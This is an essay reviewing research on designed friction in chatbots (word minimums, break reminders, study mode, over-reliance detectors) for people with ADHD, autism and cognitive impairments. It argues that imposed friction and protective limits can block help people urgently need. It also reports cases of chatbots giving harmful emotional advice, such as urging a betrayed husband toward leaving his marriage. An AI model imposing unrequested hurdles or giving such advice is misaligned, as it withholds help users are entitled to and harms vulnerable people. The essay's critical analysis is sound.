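*Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool, Tether 2.0, that divides the effort in roughly this way. When a developer describes a task, Tether asks about the requirements, constraints and technical choices, then writes a checklist of small steps. It also detects when the developer has been idle or has switched to other windows, and can send a prompt to return to work.

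Sixteen people with relevant expertise watched a demonstration video and rated how well the tool could help, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave it 4.0 for breaking down tasks and 3.8 for getting started, but 3.3 for both staying focused and finishing. They thought it was about as likely to become distracting (3.2) as to be adopted (3.1). Several worried that junior developers might come to depend on it or stop asking senior colleagues for help.

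Only two of the 16 said they had ADHD. The researchers had trouble recruiting software engineers with ADHD, and just one tried the tool, for about two weeks. He liked the planner best and said that the notifications "actually pushed me back to work". But he often described the planner's benefits as things it "could" or "would" do for him, and nobody measured whether he finished more work. The study shows that a tool can ask questions without making the user produce the plan, but not how much of a burden those questions are for people who are stuck.

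Shah and colleagues advise companies to keep extra interaction to a minimum because friction can stop people from taking up such tools. One of their experts added that what works for one person with ADHD may not work for another. In a pilot of reading aids with 14 primary-school pupils with special educational needs, Jhilal, Pasqua and colleagues (2026) similarly found that no single kind of support suited all the pupils (*Tailoring AI-Driven Reading Scaffolds to the Distinct Needs of Neurodiverse Learners*).

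### Thirteen more words

The seven-word message from the swimming pool gave the user's location, said they were overwhelmed and autistic, and asked for help. To meet Chen and Gero's 20-word minimum, the user would have had to add 13 words.

The chatbot might give a better answer if the user mentioned, for example, that the noise is the problem or that a friend is nearby. But it could ask about these things after giving some immediate help.

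Chen and Gero's prototype also keeps its reply to about half the length of the prompt, so even a 20-word message would get only about ten words back. That is enough for little more than "Find somewhere quiet, sit down and breathe out slowly".

They designed the minimum for writing tasks, so the pool message doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the minimum would work badly in a general-purpose chatbot. Other designs might do better. For example, a chatbot that gave its advice one sentence at a time, like another of their prototypes, could be easier for someone who is overwhelmed to follow.

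Ma and colleagues propose outlines for tasks, so they presumably wouldn't require one from someone at a pool. But people sometimes need help with a task and with their distress at the same time. Someone who writes that they are panicking about an essay due tomorrow needs to calm down and to start the essay.

### Accessibility standards and extra steps

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, gives advice on designing for people with cognitive disabilities, and most of it favors reducing friction. W3C's *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2021) lists what these users need, including to enter "as little information as possible", to reach a feature in the fewest easy steps, and to know how to start a task. According to W3C, people with cognitive disabilities may be unable to use a site that doesn't meet such needs, while other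 people usually can.

An extra step can therefore look harmless when its effects are averaged across users. If 95 out of 100 users lose ten seconds and the other five give up, the typical user loses only ten seconds.

W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* on short paths recommends including only the necessary steps and keeping optional ones separate. It gives the example of a person with early dementia who tries to buy a phone, but the site first offers headphones and other items, and the person becomes confused and leaves without the phone. The example is not a research finding. Designers of friction could reply that the headphones serve the shop, whereas an outline is meant to serve the user, but a person asked for one might still leave.

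W3C calls this advice essential for some people, but sites can meet its formal standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), without following it. WCAG has three levels, from A (the most basic) to AAA (the strictest). Its rules on time limits, interruptions and repeated entry are relevant to chatbot friction, but none bans it.

W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* explains that users must be able to turn off, adjust or extend a time limit. If a site relies on extensions, it must warn users and give them at least 20 seconds to ask for more time with a simple action. NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 2.2.1* adds that users must be able to extend the limit at least ten times, and it makes exceptions for events such as live auctions. The rule protects people who need more time, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from making them wait. It is more relevant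 to a reply that disappears after 15 seconds, as in one of Chen and Gero's prototypes. But users could uncover that text again, so it's unclear whether the design would break the rule.

W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Design Pattern* on interruptions explains that people with memory or attention difficulties may abandon even a very important task after being interrupted. A break reminder could therefore lead someone who has finally started their taxes to abandon them. Under a Level AAA rule in W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0*, users must be able to postpone or suppress interruptions except in emergencies. A break reminder that nobody could switch off would seem to fail this rule.

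But W3C accepts some reminders, since some people need them to get back to what they were doing. Tether's notifications also help with this, because they send the developer back to the task. W3C wants users to control when and how often reminders appear.

According to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.7 Redundant Entry (Level A)*, a site that needs the same information twice in one process must fill in the user's earlier answer or let them select it, because people who have to remember it may give up or make mistakes. The rule doesn't apply when re-entering the information is essential, as in a memory game. Designers of deliberate friction could reasonably call effort essential for a student practising an argument, but not for someone who just wants to file a tax return.

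The rule doesn't apply when someone closes a session and comes back later, so a company could limit a chatbot's memory between emotional conversations, as Shi and colleagues propose, without breaking the rule. Tether, by contrast, saves conversations and checklists so that a developer who gets distracted can pick up where they left off.

### Who gives up when there are more steps?

Friction would be easier to defend if it mainly deterred people who needed little help. Research on administrative burden, the effort of dealing with government, offers some evidence on whether it does. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide that effort into finding out about a programme, complying with its requirements, and coping with the stress or stigma of applying. A chatbot that requires an outline mostly adds compliance effort, though repeated questions could also add stress.

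Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, argue that people need executive function to handle administrative demands. Illness and poverty can weaken it, so the people who most need help may also find it hardest to apply. The objection to beneficial friction in chatbots is similar, that it may be hardest on the people who most need the chatbot's help.

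Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found a pattern consistent with this in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), a study of the closure of US Social Security offices, where people could get help applying for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%, so the closures had put off many people who would have qualified. The effects were largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. But besides adding a step, closing an office takes away help and makes other offices busier.

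In another case, the obstacles mainly kept out people with less need. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but weren't receiving it. Over nine months, 6% enrolled without any intervention, 11% after being told they were likely to qualify, and 18% when they were also offered help applying. The people who enrolled because of the information or help were less needy, on average, than those who enrolled without either.

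So extra steps can put off the people with the most need or the people with the least. These studies don't show which would happen with a chatbot, where each request matters much less than a benefit claim, and neither looked specifically at autism or ADHD. But they show that a company can't assume the people who get past an obstacle are the ones who needed help most, because some may just be better at getting past obstacles.

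### A scaffold or a pair of glasses?

Ma and colleagues' proposal assumes that a chatbot should be a scaffold that people eventually stop needing. The alternative is to treat it as a lasting aid, like glasses. Nobody asks people with poor eyesight to squint before putting on their glasses, because squinting wouldn't improve their eyes.

Disability researchers have often questioned whether doing without help is the right goal. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) points out that a person who gets about "independently" in a power wheelchair still depends on paved roads, electricity and maintenance. It also describes wheelchair users who sometimes preferred to let a carer do a task because using the technology themselves wasn't worth the effort. On this view, someone who lets a chatbot make their to-do list and spends the energy on the tasks themselves is making a sensible choice. One dyslexic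 user in Carik and colleagues' study called language models a "writing version of a calculator".

*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a user with ADHD who had been "going through life unassisted" and found that ChatGPT "gives me a way to put all my scattered thoughts in one place". The user admitted to depending on it but saw that as a necessary relief. A University of Technology Sydney blog post also praises AI as "low-friction support" for executive function, but warns that relying on it too much for reassurance or social rehearsal could erode people's confidence or independence.

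There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with glasses, however. A company can change a chatbot overnight with an update, which can't happen to a pair of glasses. People who wear glasses still decide what to look at, whereas a chatbot that sets someone's priorities every morning influences what they do with their day, and may set them badly. Unlike eyesight, planning may also improve with practice, at least for some people.

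How much practice a chatbot displaces depends on what people would do without it. Suppose someone with ten tasks a week would start three without a chatbot and eight with one (the numbers are invented). If they ask the chatbot about all ten, they lose the practice of starting those three alone. They lose no practice on the other five, because they wouldn't have started those without the chatbot. If an outline requirement brought the total back down to three, they would regain that practice but leave five more tasks undone.

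The answer may also differ by skill. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) mentions a dyslexic student who asked how far people still need to learn spelling when AI can correct it. Losing some spelling ability might matter little to that student, but losing the ability to decide what to do first would affect almost everything the student does. A person could reasonably want lasting help with spelling but only temporary support while learning to decide what to do first.

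### Is there evidence of lost skills?

The evidence that chatbots weaken skills in this group is mostly personal accounts and fears. The user who couldn't send an email is one example. Another user, in Carik and colleagues' study, worried about "further atrophy of already weak skills", but meant social skills. Based on the proportions in that study, worries about over-reliance of any kind made up only about 1% to 2% of the entries in each group of communities. That doesn't show the problem is rare, since people may not notice a skill fading until they need it.

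In Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults in general, some participants also felt that their abilities had weakened and that they had lost confidence as a result. But the survey didn't test their abilities, and people can lose confidence in a skill without getting worse at it. To find out whether using a chatbot weakens planning, researchers would have to test people's planning without it, before and after months of use, and compare them with similar people who didn't use one.

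It is not yet clear whether people lose skills by relying on chatbots, or how many would give up if they had to write an outline first. But the harm from giving up would come sooner, because someone who can't get help with a tax return may miss the deadline this month. It may also be harder to detect, since a person who abandons a request leaves no complaint.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, found a related problem among 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment. They interviewed 31 of them and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. Protective features, such as limits on what an AI system could do, helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment. As impairment worsened, the conflict between safety and autonomy became less visible, because people were less able to notice the limits or object to them.

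Meng and colleagues draw on the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should be free to take reasonable risks. Relying on a chatbot to plan the day could be such a risk. Most adults with ADHD can weigh it for themselves, and some of Carik and colleagues' users already do. One autistic user, who feared that ChatGPT might make it too easy to give up real friends, planned to set their own limits.

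## Can friction be limited to the people and moments it helps?

Adding friction for everyone also slows down people who weren't over-relying on the chatbot. That may be acceptable if they lose a few seconds, but not if some of them give up on help they need. To be more selective, a company can let users choose the friction themselves, have software decide when to apply it, or move it to a calmer time. Moving it looks safest for people who need help quickly, though the best evidence for this approach comes from students preparing for an exam.

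### When is friction for everyone worth it?

Suppose that a share q of sessions involve over-reliance. Friction brings an average gain of B in each of those sessions and an average cost of C in each of the rest. Adding it to every session pays only when

qB > (1 − q)C

which is the same as saying that q must be greater than C / (B + C). The table works through two cases with invented numbers.

| Per 100 sessions (invented numbers) | Casual questions | Urgent support |
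|---|---|---|
| Sessions with over-reliance | 20 | 20 |
| Average gain in each of these (B) | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average cost in each of the other 80 (C) | 15 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Total gain | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Total cost | 20 minutes | 960 minutes |
| Over-reliance needed to break even | About 5% of sessions | About 71% of sessions |

If one person in ten gives up and loses help worth two hours, while the other nine lose almost nothing, the average loss is about 12 minutes per person. Friction that hardly bothers most people can therefore still do more harm than good.

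If over-reliance occurs in 20% of urgent sessions, friction would have to gain 48 minutes in each over-reliant session to break even. A gain that large is conceivable if a pause could stop someone from acting on a delusion, but the studies of delusional conversations didn't test whether a pause can do that.

Companies don't know these quantities for their own users. The economists Manski and Sheshinski warn that choosing the best paternalistic policy takes extensive knowledge that planners rarely have. They also point out that planners can misjudge the odds, just like the people they want to protect.

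Under the inequality, targeting has to raise q or lower C. If friction appears in only some sessions, q becomes the share of those sessions that involve over-reliance, so choosing them more accurately raises q. Moving friction to a time when users aren't in a hurry lowers C.

### Friction that people switch on

Many self-control tools work as commitment devices. Someone who expects to be tempted later sets a limit now, and the tool enforces it. The right strictness is hard to find, because people easily dismiss a weak limit but may abandon a tool that imposes a strong one. HabitLab, an earlier research tool, offered interventions of varying difficulty. Its users tended to start with the hard ones and gradually switch to easier ones, though they still hoped to go back to the hard ones.

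Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) gave that summary of HabitLab in *SwitchTube*, where they also tested a gentler approach. They built a YouTube viewing app with two modes. Focus opens with a search bar and hides recommendations unless the user turns them on. Explore opens with recommendations and plays one video after another. Forty-six people each spent one week with Explore, one with Focus and one with a version that let them switch between the two.

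| Typical participant | Explore only | Focus only | Switchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

People rated the switchable version highest. It scored statistically significantly higher than Explore on all three ratings, but significantly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. People switched modes a median of 8.5 times during the week. Some searched for a video in Focus, watched it, and only then turned on recommendations. Focus didn't reduce viewing time, but several people felt they had spent the time better. For a chatbot meant to keep people thinking, this may be a more useful result than a reduction in time spent.

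The comparison with Explore makes the other versions look better than they are, because the researchers designed Explore to be distracting, adding the word "viral" to every search. The switchable version also always came last, when people knew the app best.

For their experiment, Lukoff and colleagues recruited only people who were already trying to change their YouTube use or planned to within a month. Such people made up 48% of the 606 users they surveyed. Another 45% felt in control of their use and had no plans to change it. The experiment can't show whether those people would ever turn on Focus, or whether any of them should.

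Optional friction suits chatbots because one person uses them for many things. When Chen and Gero asked participants to design their own chatbot, many described a chatbot that could switch between reflective questions and direct help. One participant thought Socratic questions would be useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing. Users of one sec make a similar choice when they pick which apps to put it on, but a person may use the same chatbot app to write an essay and to get help during a panic attack. They would have to change the setting at the right time, or set it separately for different kinds of conversation.

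### Study mode

The best-known optional friction in a chatbot is ChatGPT's study mode. It uses guiding questions, hints and quizzes to help students work through a problem (OpenAI, *Introducing study mode*, 2025). If a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025). But the student can turn study mode off at any point in the conversation. At launch, parents couldn't lock it on (BGR, *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*).

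There is some evidence that study mode helps people learn. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some could use study mode, while a control group had ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. The students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems cut into their study time.

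The control group had no AI, so the result doesn't show that study mode beats ordinary ChatGPT. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises a closer comparison, a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse when they later had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. Withholding answers can therefore protect learning, at least when students can't turn the restriction off.

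It is much less clear who would turn study mode on and keep it on. OpenAI reports that students with access to the mode in its study used it to varying extents, but gives no figures. Students often say they want this kind of help. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 330 secondary school students in China, 65.6% said that when they were stuck they wanted hints so they could continue thinking, and only 3% wanted the answer.

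Students may not use AI the way they say they want to. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) analysed chats by 98 adolescents, about 70% of whom had said beforehand that they wanted the AI to check their understanding. In the chats, most rarely mentioned what they did or didn't understand. These results are provisional because an AI sorted the messages and the researchers were still checking its work. Surveys cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* found that 54% of college students in science and technical subjects used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

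These findings fit what happened with Detox, whose users often disabled its optional nudge. People may want friction and still avoid it when they have something to finish. A company could make study mode easier to stick with by letting students turn it on once for a whole course. They could still switch it off, but wouldn't have to decide every evening to switch it on.

### The people who turn it down

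The people most likely to over-rely on chatbots may be the least likely to accept optional friction. *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a study of six designers, three of them students. In four seven-minute rounds, each used an AI tool to come up with ideas for a product to help students. The tool showed its ideas normally in the first round, hid every second word in the second, revealed the text one word at a time in the third, and gave only a cryptic metaphor in the fourth.

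Some participants made good use of the friction. One thought up ideas while waiting for the text, and another picked out keywords from the broken sentences. But the designer who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction rejected all three kinds, saying, "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on." Kocaballi and colleagues call this the "Seamlessness Trap", in which the people who most need friction are least willing to accept it.

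The idea is plausible, but the study is far too small to establish it. Only two of the six participants resisted the friction, and only one of those is described as copying the AI's output. The other gave up on the metaphors, which everyone did last, so tiredness may have contributed. The study also didn't test whether friction improved anyone's designs, so a professional who cares about speed may have been right that half-hidden text was a waste of time.

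The meal experiment suggests the opposite, since the people who liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones were those who enjoyed hard thinking. People's willingness to accept friction may depend more on the task and the design than on a fixed trait.

Even if the selection problem is real, compulsory friction doesn't necessarily solve it. The reluctant designer tried to get around the metaphors by asking for new, more concrete ideas. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining what friction is for and always giving people a way out, though they acknowledge that an easy way out may defeat the purpose. A way out matters more for emotional or executive support than for product ideas. Someone who rejects friction when seeking such support may be over-relying, or may know that they can't manage the extra step.

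### When software decides

Software could apply friction without being asked, which works best when the situation is easy to recognise. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) describes a computer science assistant that checks whether a question is about homework and, if so, sends the student to a homework mode that doesn't give direct answers. About 54% of conversations took place in that mode. Students made less use of the practice mode, which had no automatic detection. Students may simply have had more homework than interest in practising, and these counts don't show how often the detector was wrong.

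Over-reliance is harder to recognise than a homework question. *Brainrot* (2026) proposes that assistants detect it and suggest stopping, or that companies enforce time quotas. Its simplest version uses a fixed time threshold, which would have the same weakness as the three-hour reminders some laws require. Systems such as Engage-to-Unlock by Su and colleagues respond to what someone has contributed, but they only work for tasks where that contribution can be recognised.

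*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to detect emotional over-reliance. The researchers studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours, such as seeking comfort from the AI or letting it judge whether one's feelings were justified. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. They found harm linked to the AI in 10.5% of the histories, most often negative emotions.

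These behaviours are therefore much more common than visible harm. If any one of them triggered friction, most users would encounter it, including many who had only treated the chatbot as a friend. But five of the histories contained 61% of the messages showing these behaviours, so a system that responded only to intense, repeated patterns could spare most users the friction.

At least one version of the detectors met the researchers' standard for accuracy on 12 of the 14 behaviours. No version met it for people saying they didn't need to talk to anyone else or for people returning compulsively, two of the behaviours that worry lawmakers most. The first appeared only five times and the second only once, so there were very few cases to detect.

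The test sets were also easier than real use in one important way, because one message in five was a real example of the behaviour, far more than in ordinary conversations. People deferred to the AI's emotional judgment in only about 7 of every 1,000 ordinary messages. The best detector of such deference scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are right.

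If both of those figures were 93%, the detector would have raised a false alarm on just under 2% of the other messages in the test. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary messages would produce about 64 correct alarms and 174 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. The real share of false alarms might be lower, because half of the other messages in the test contained similar behaviours and were probably harder to tell apart.

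With the invented values in the table, a pause triggered by such alarms would be worthwhile for casual questions, where over-reliance needs to be present only 5% of the time, but not for urgent support, where it needs to be present 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that more disruptive interventions should require stronger evidence. They suggest starting gently, for example by having the chatbot ask someone who keeps deferring to it what they think before it gives its own view. They haven't tested these responses.

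They would also wait for a pattern to recur before acting. This should filter out random errors, but not errors that repeat because someone always writes affectionately.

A chatbot could also use detection to remove friction when someone is struggling. In a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that 44.3% of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation to avoid exasperating students. One tutor said that students often got frustrated and lost interest in the question, so the tutor had to step in. A chatbot that recognised distress could similarly drop a word minimum or postpone a break reminder. If it misjudged, it would either skip a pause for a user who wasn't distressed or impose the full delay on one who was.

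### The price of being watched

Software has to follow intimate conversations over time to detect dependence. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, especially if a company kept the results as a profile or used them to make its chatbot more engaging. They ran their own detectors on local computers because they considered the conversations too sensitive to send to an outside company.

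Even in mathematics lessons, students object to some kinds of monitoring. In the survey by Li and colleagues, they were willing to share only some information with an AI tutor.

| Information about the student | Willing to let an AI tutor use it |
|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
| Common types of mistake | 73.0% |
| Time spent stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |

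Students also wanted help more when they were stuck halfway through a problem (73.7%) than when they were distracted (23.0%). They seem to accept monitoring of their work more readily than monitoring of themselves. Detecting emotional dependence requires monitoring the person, and people who turn to a chatbot because they fear judgment may confide less if they know it is assessing them. A system that watched only for what the user had asked it to would collect less data and might feel less intrusive, but it would again miss people who didn't want to be monitored.

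### Before or after the difficult moment

Some friction can come at a time when people aren't using the chatbot. Sebastian Gallegos ran two experiments with econometrics students at a Chilean university, who had an AI assistant built for the course. Before the midterm exam, emails encouraged some students to use the assistant. This increased use but didn't improve their results. Before the final exam, emails to a newly chosen half of the students explained how to use it well, suggesting that they ask for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions, and check the answers.

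Gallegos (2026) reports in *Guidance Over Adoption* that the second set of emails raised the share of students using the assistant like a tutor by 10 percentage points. Their exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. The gains came from questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple choice. Nothing slowed students down while they used the assistant.

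This result is encouraging because three emails changed how people used a chatbot without blocking anyone. But the study covered only one course at a selective university, the students reported their own use, and a final exam is a strong reason to take advice. The timing of the exam was also known months ahead, unlike that of a panic attack.

The same approach could still suit emotional and executive support. On a calm day, someone could tell a chatbot which friends to suggest contacting, what usually helps them settle, and when to suggest stopping. If they later wrote that they were overwhelmed, the chatbot could follow those instructions immediately. Someone who struggles to start work could tell the chatbot on Sunday to offer one task at a time on Monday, without asking questions first. Planning would still take effort, but they could choose when to do it.

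The chatbot could follow up after the urgent moment, perhaps asking the next day whether the user sent the tax return or would like to practise the first step alone next time. For people worried about their habits, a weekly summary of when and why they used the chatbot could prompt reflection without interrupting them. Chen and Gero mention a prototype, Usage Mirror, meant to help people monitor themselves in this way.

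Following up with users has drawbacks too. The chatbot has to remember sensitive information, and people may ignore a review once they feel better. A message that asks how someone is doing can bring them back for another long conversation, which would suit a company that wanted more use. It would be safer to let users decide whether to receive follow-ups and to let them answer with a single tap.

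Letting people skip the friction is attractive because it makes C in the inequality small. A review that helps only a few people could be worthwhile if everyone else can skip it without losing anything, which they can't do with a compulsory outline.

### Changing the help instead of slowing it

A chatbot can also give a different kind of help straight away. The simplest change is a shorter answer, which someone who is overwhelmed may find easier to follow. But shorter answers don't always save time, and in Chen and Gero's study, limiting replies to one sentence led people to send more prompts and spend longer on each paragraph. That limit would be less of a problem at the swimming pool, where one useful sentence might be enough, as long as the user could ask for more.

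A chatbot can also flatter people less without taking any longer, but the tone is hard to get right. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues talked to an often critical character about her boyfriend, and it kept tracing her problems back to her own emotional patterns. She told it, "I feel like you're blaming me for what happened," but she kept asking for its advice, so its harshness didn't stop her from relying on it. A chatbot can question someone's interpretation of an argument without telling them that they caused it.

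Offering one small next step would help most directly with executive dysfunction. The evidence is thin but favourable. Tether's reviewers rated its ability to break down tasks more highly than any other feature, but nobody has measured whether breaking down tasks helps people finish more work.

In emotional matters, the next step needs to have small consequences as well as take little effort. A man in the chat histories had just learned that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful. He grew angry at a chatbot's sentimental replies and asked for concrete guidance. The chatbot suggested, among other things, that leaving the marriage might help him heal. A better next step that evening might have been to call his brother or get some sleep.

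The most relevant test is a trial of Flourish, an app that encouraged students to contact someone. Their loneliness fell faster than the control group's, but the trial tested the whole app, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the encouragement.

The user also has to be able to act on the suggestion. One woman in the chat histories was struggling with her family, and her chatbot urged her to see a therapist. She replied that she couldn't afford one, and she seems to have felt worse for the reminder. She also said that she had good friends but didn't see how talking to them would help. The chatbot could have asked which of them she trusted most and offered to help her write the first message.
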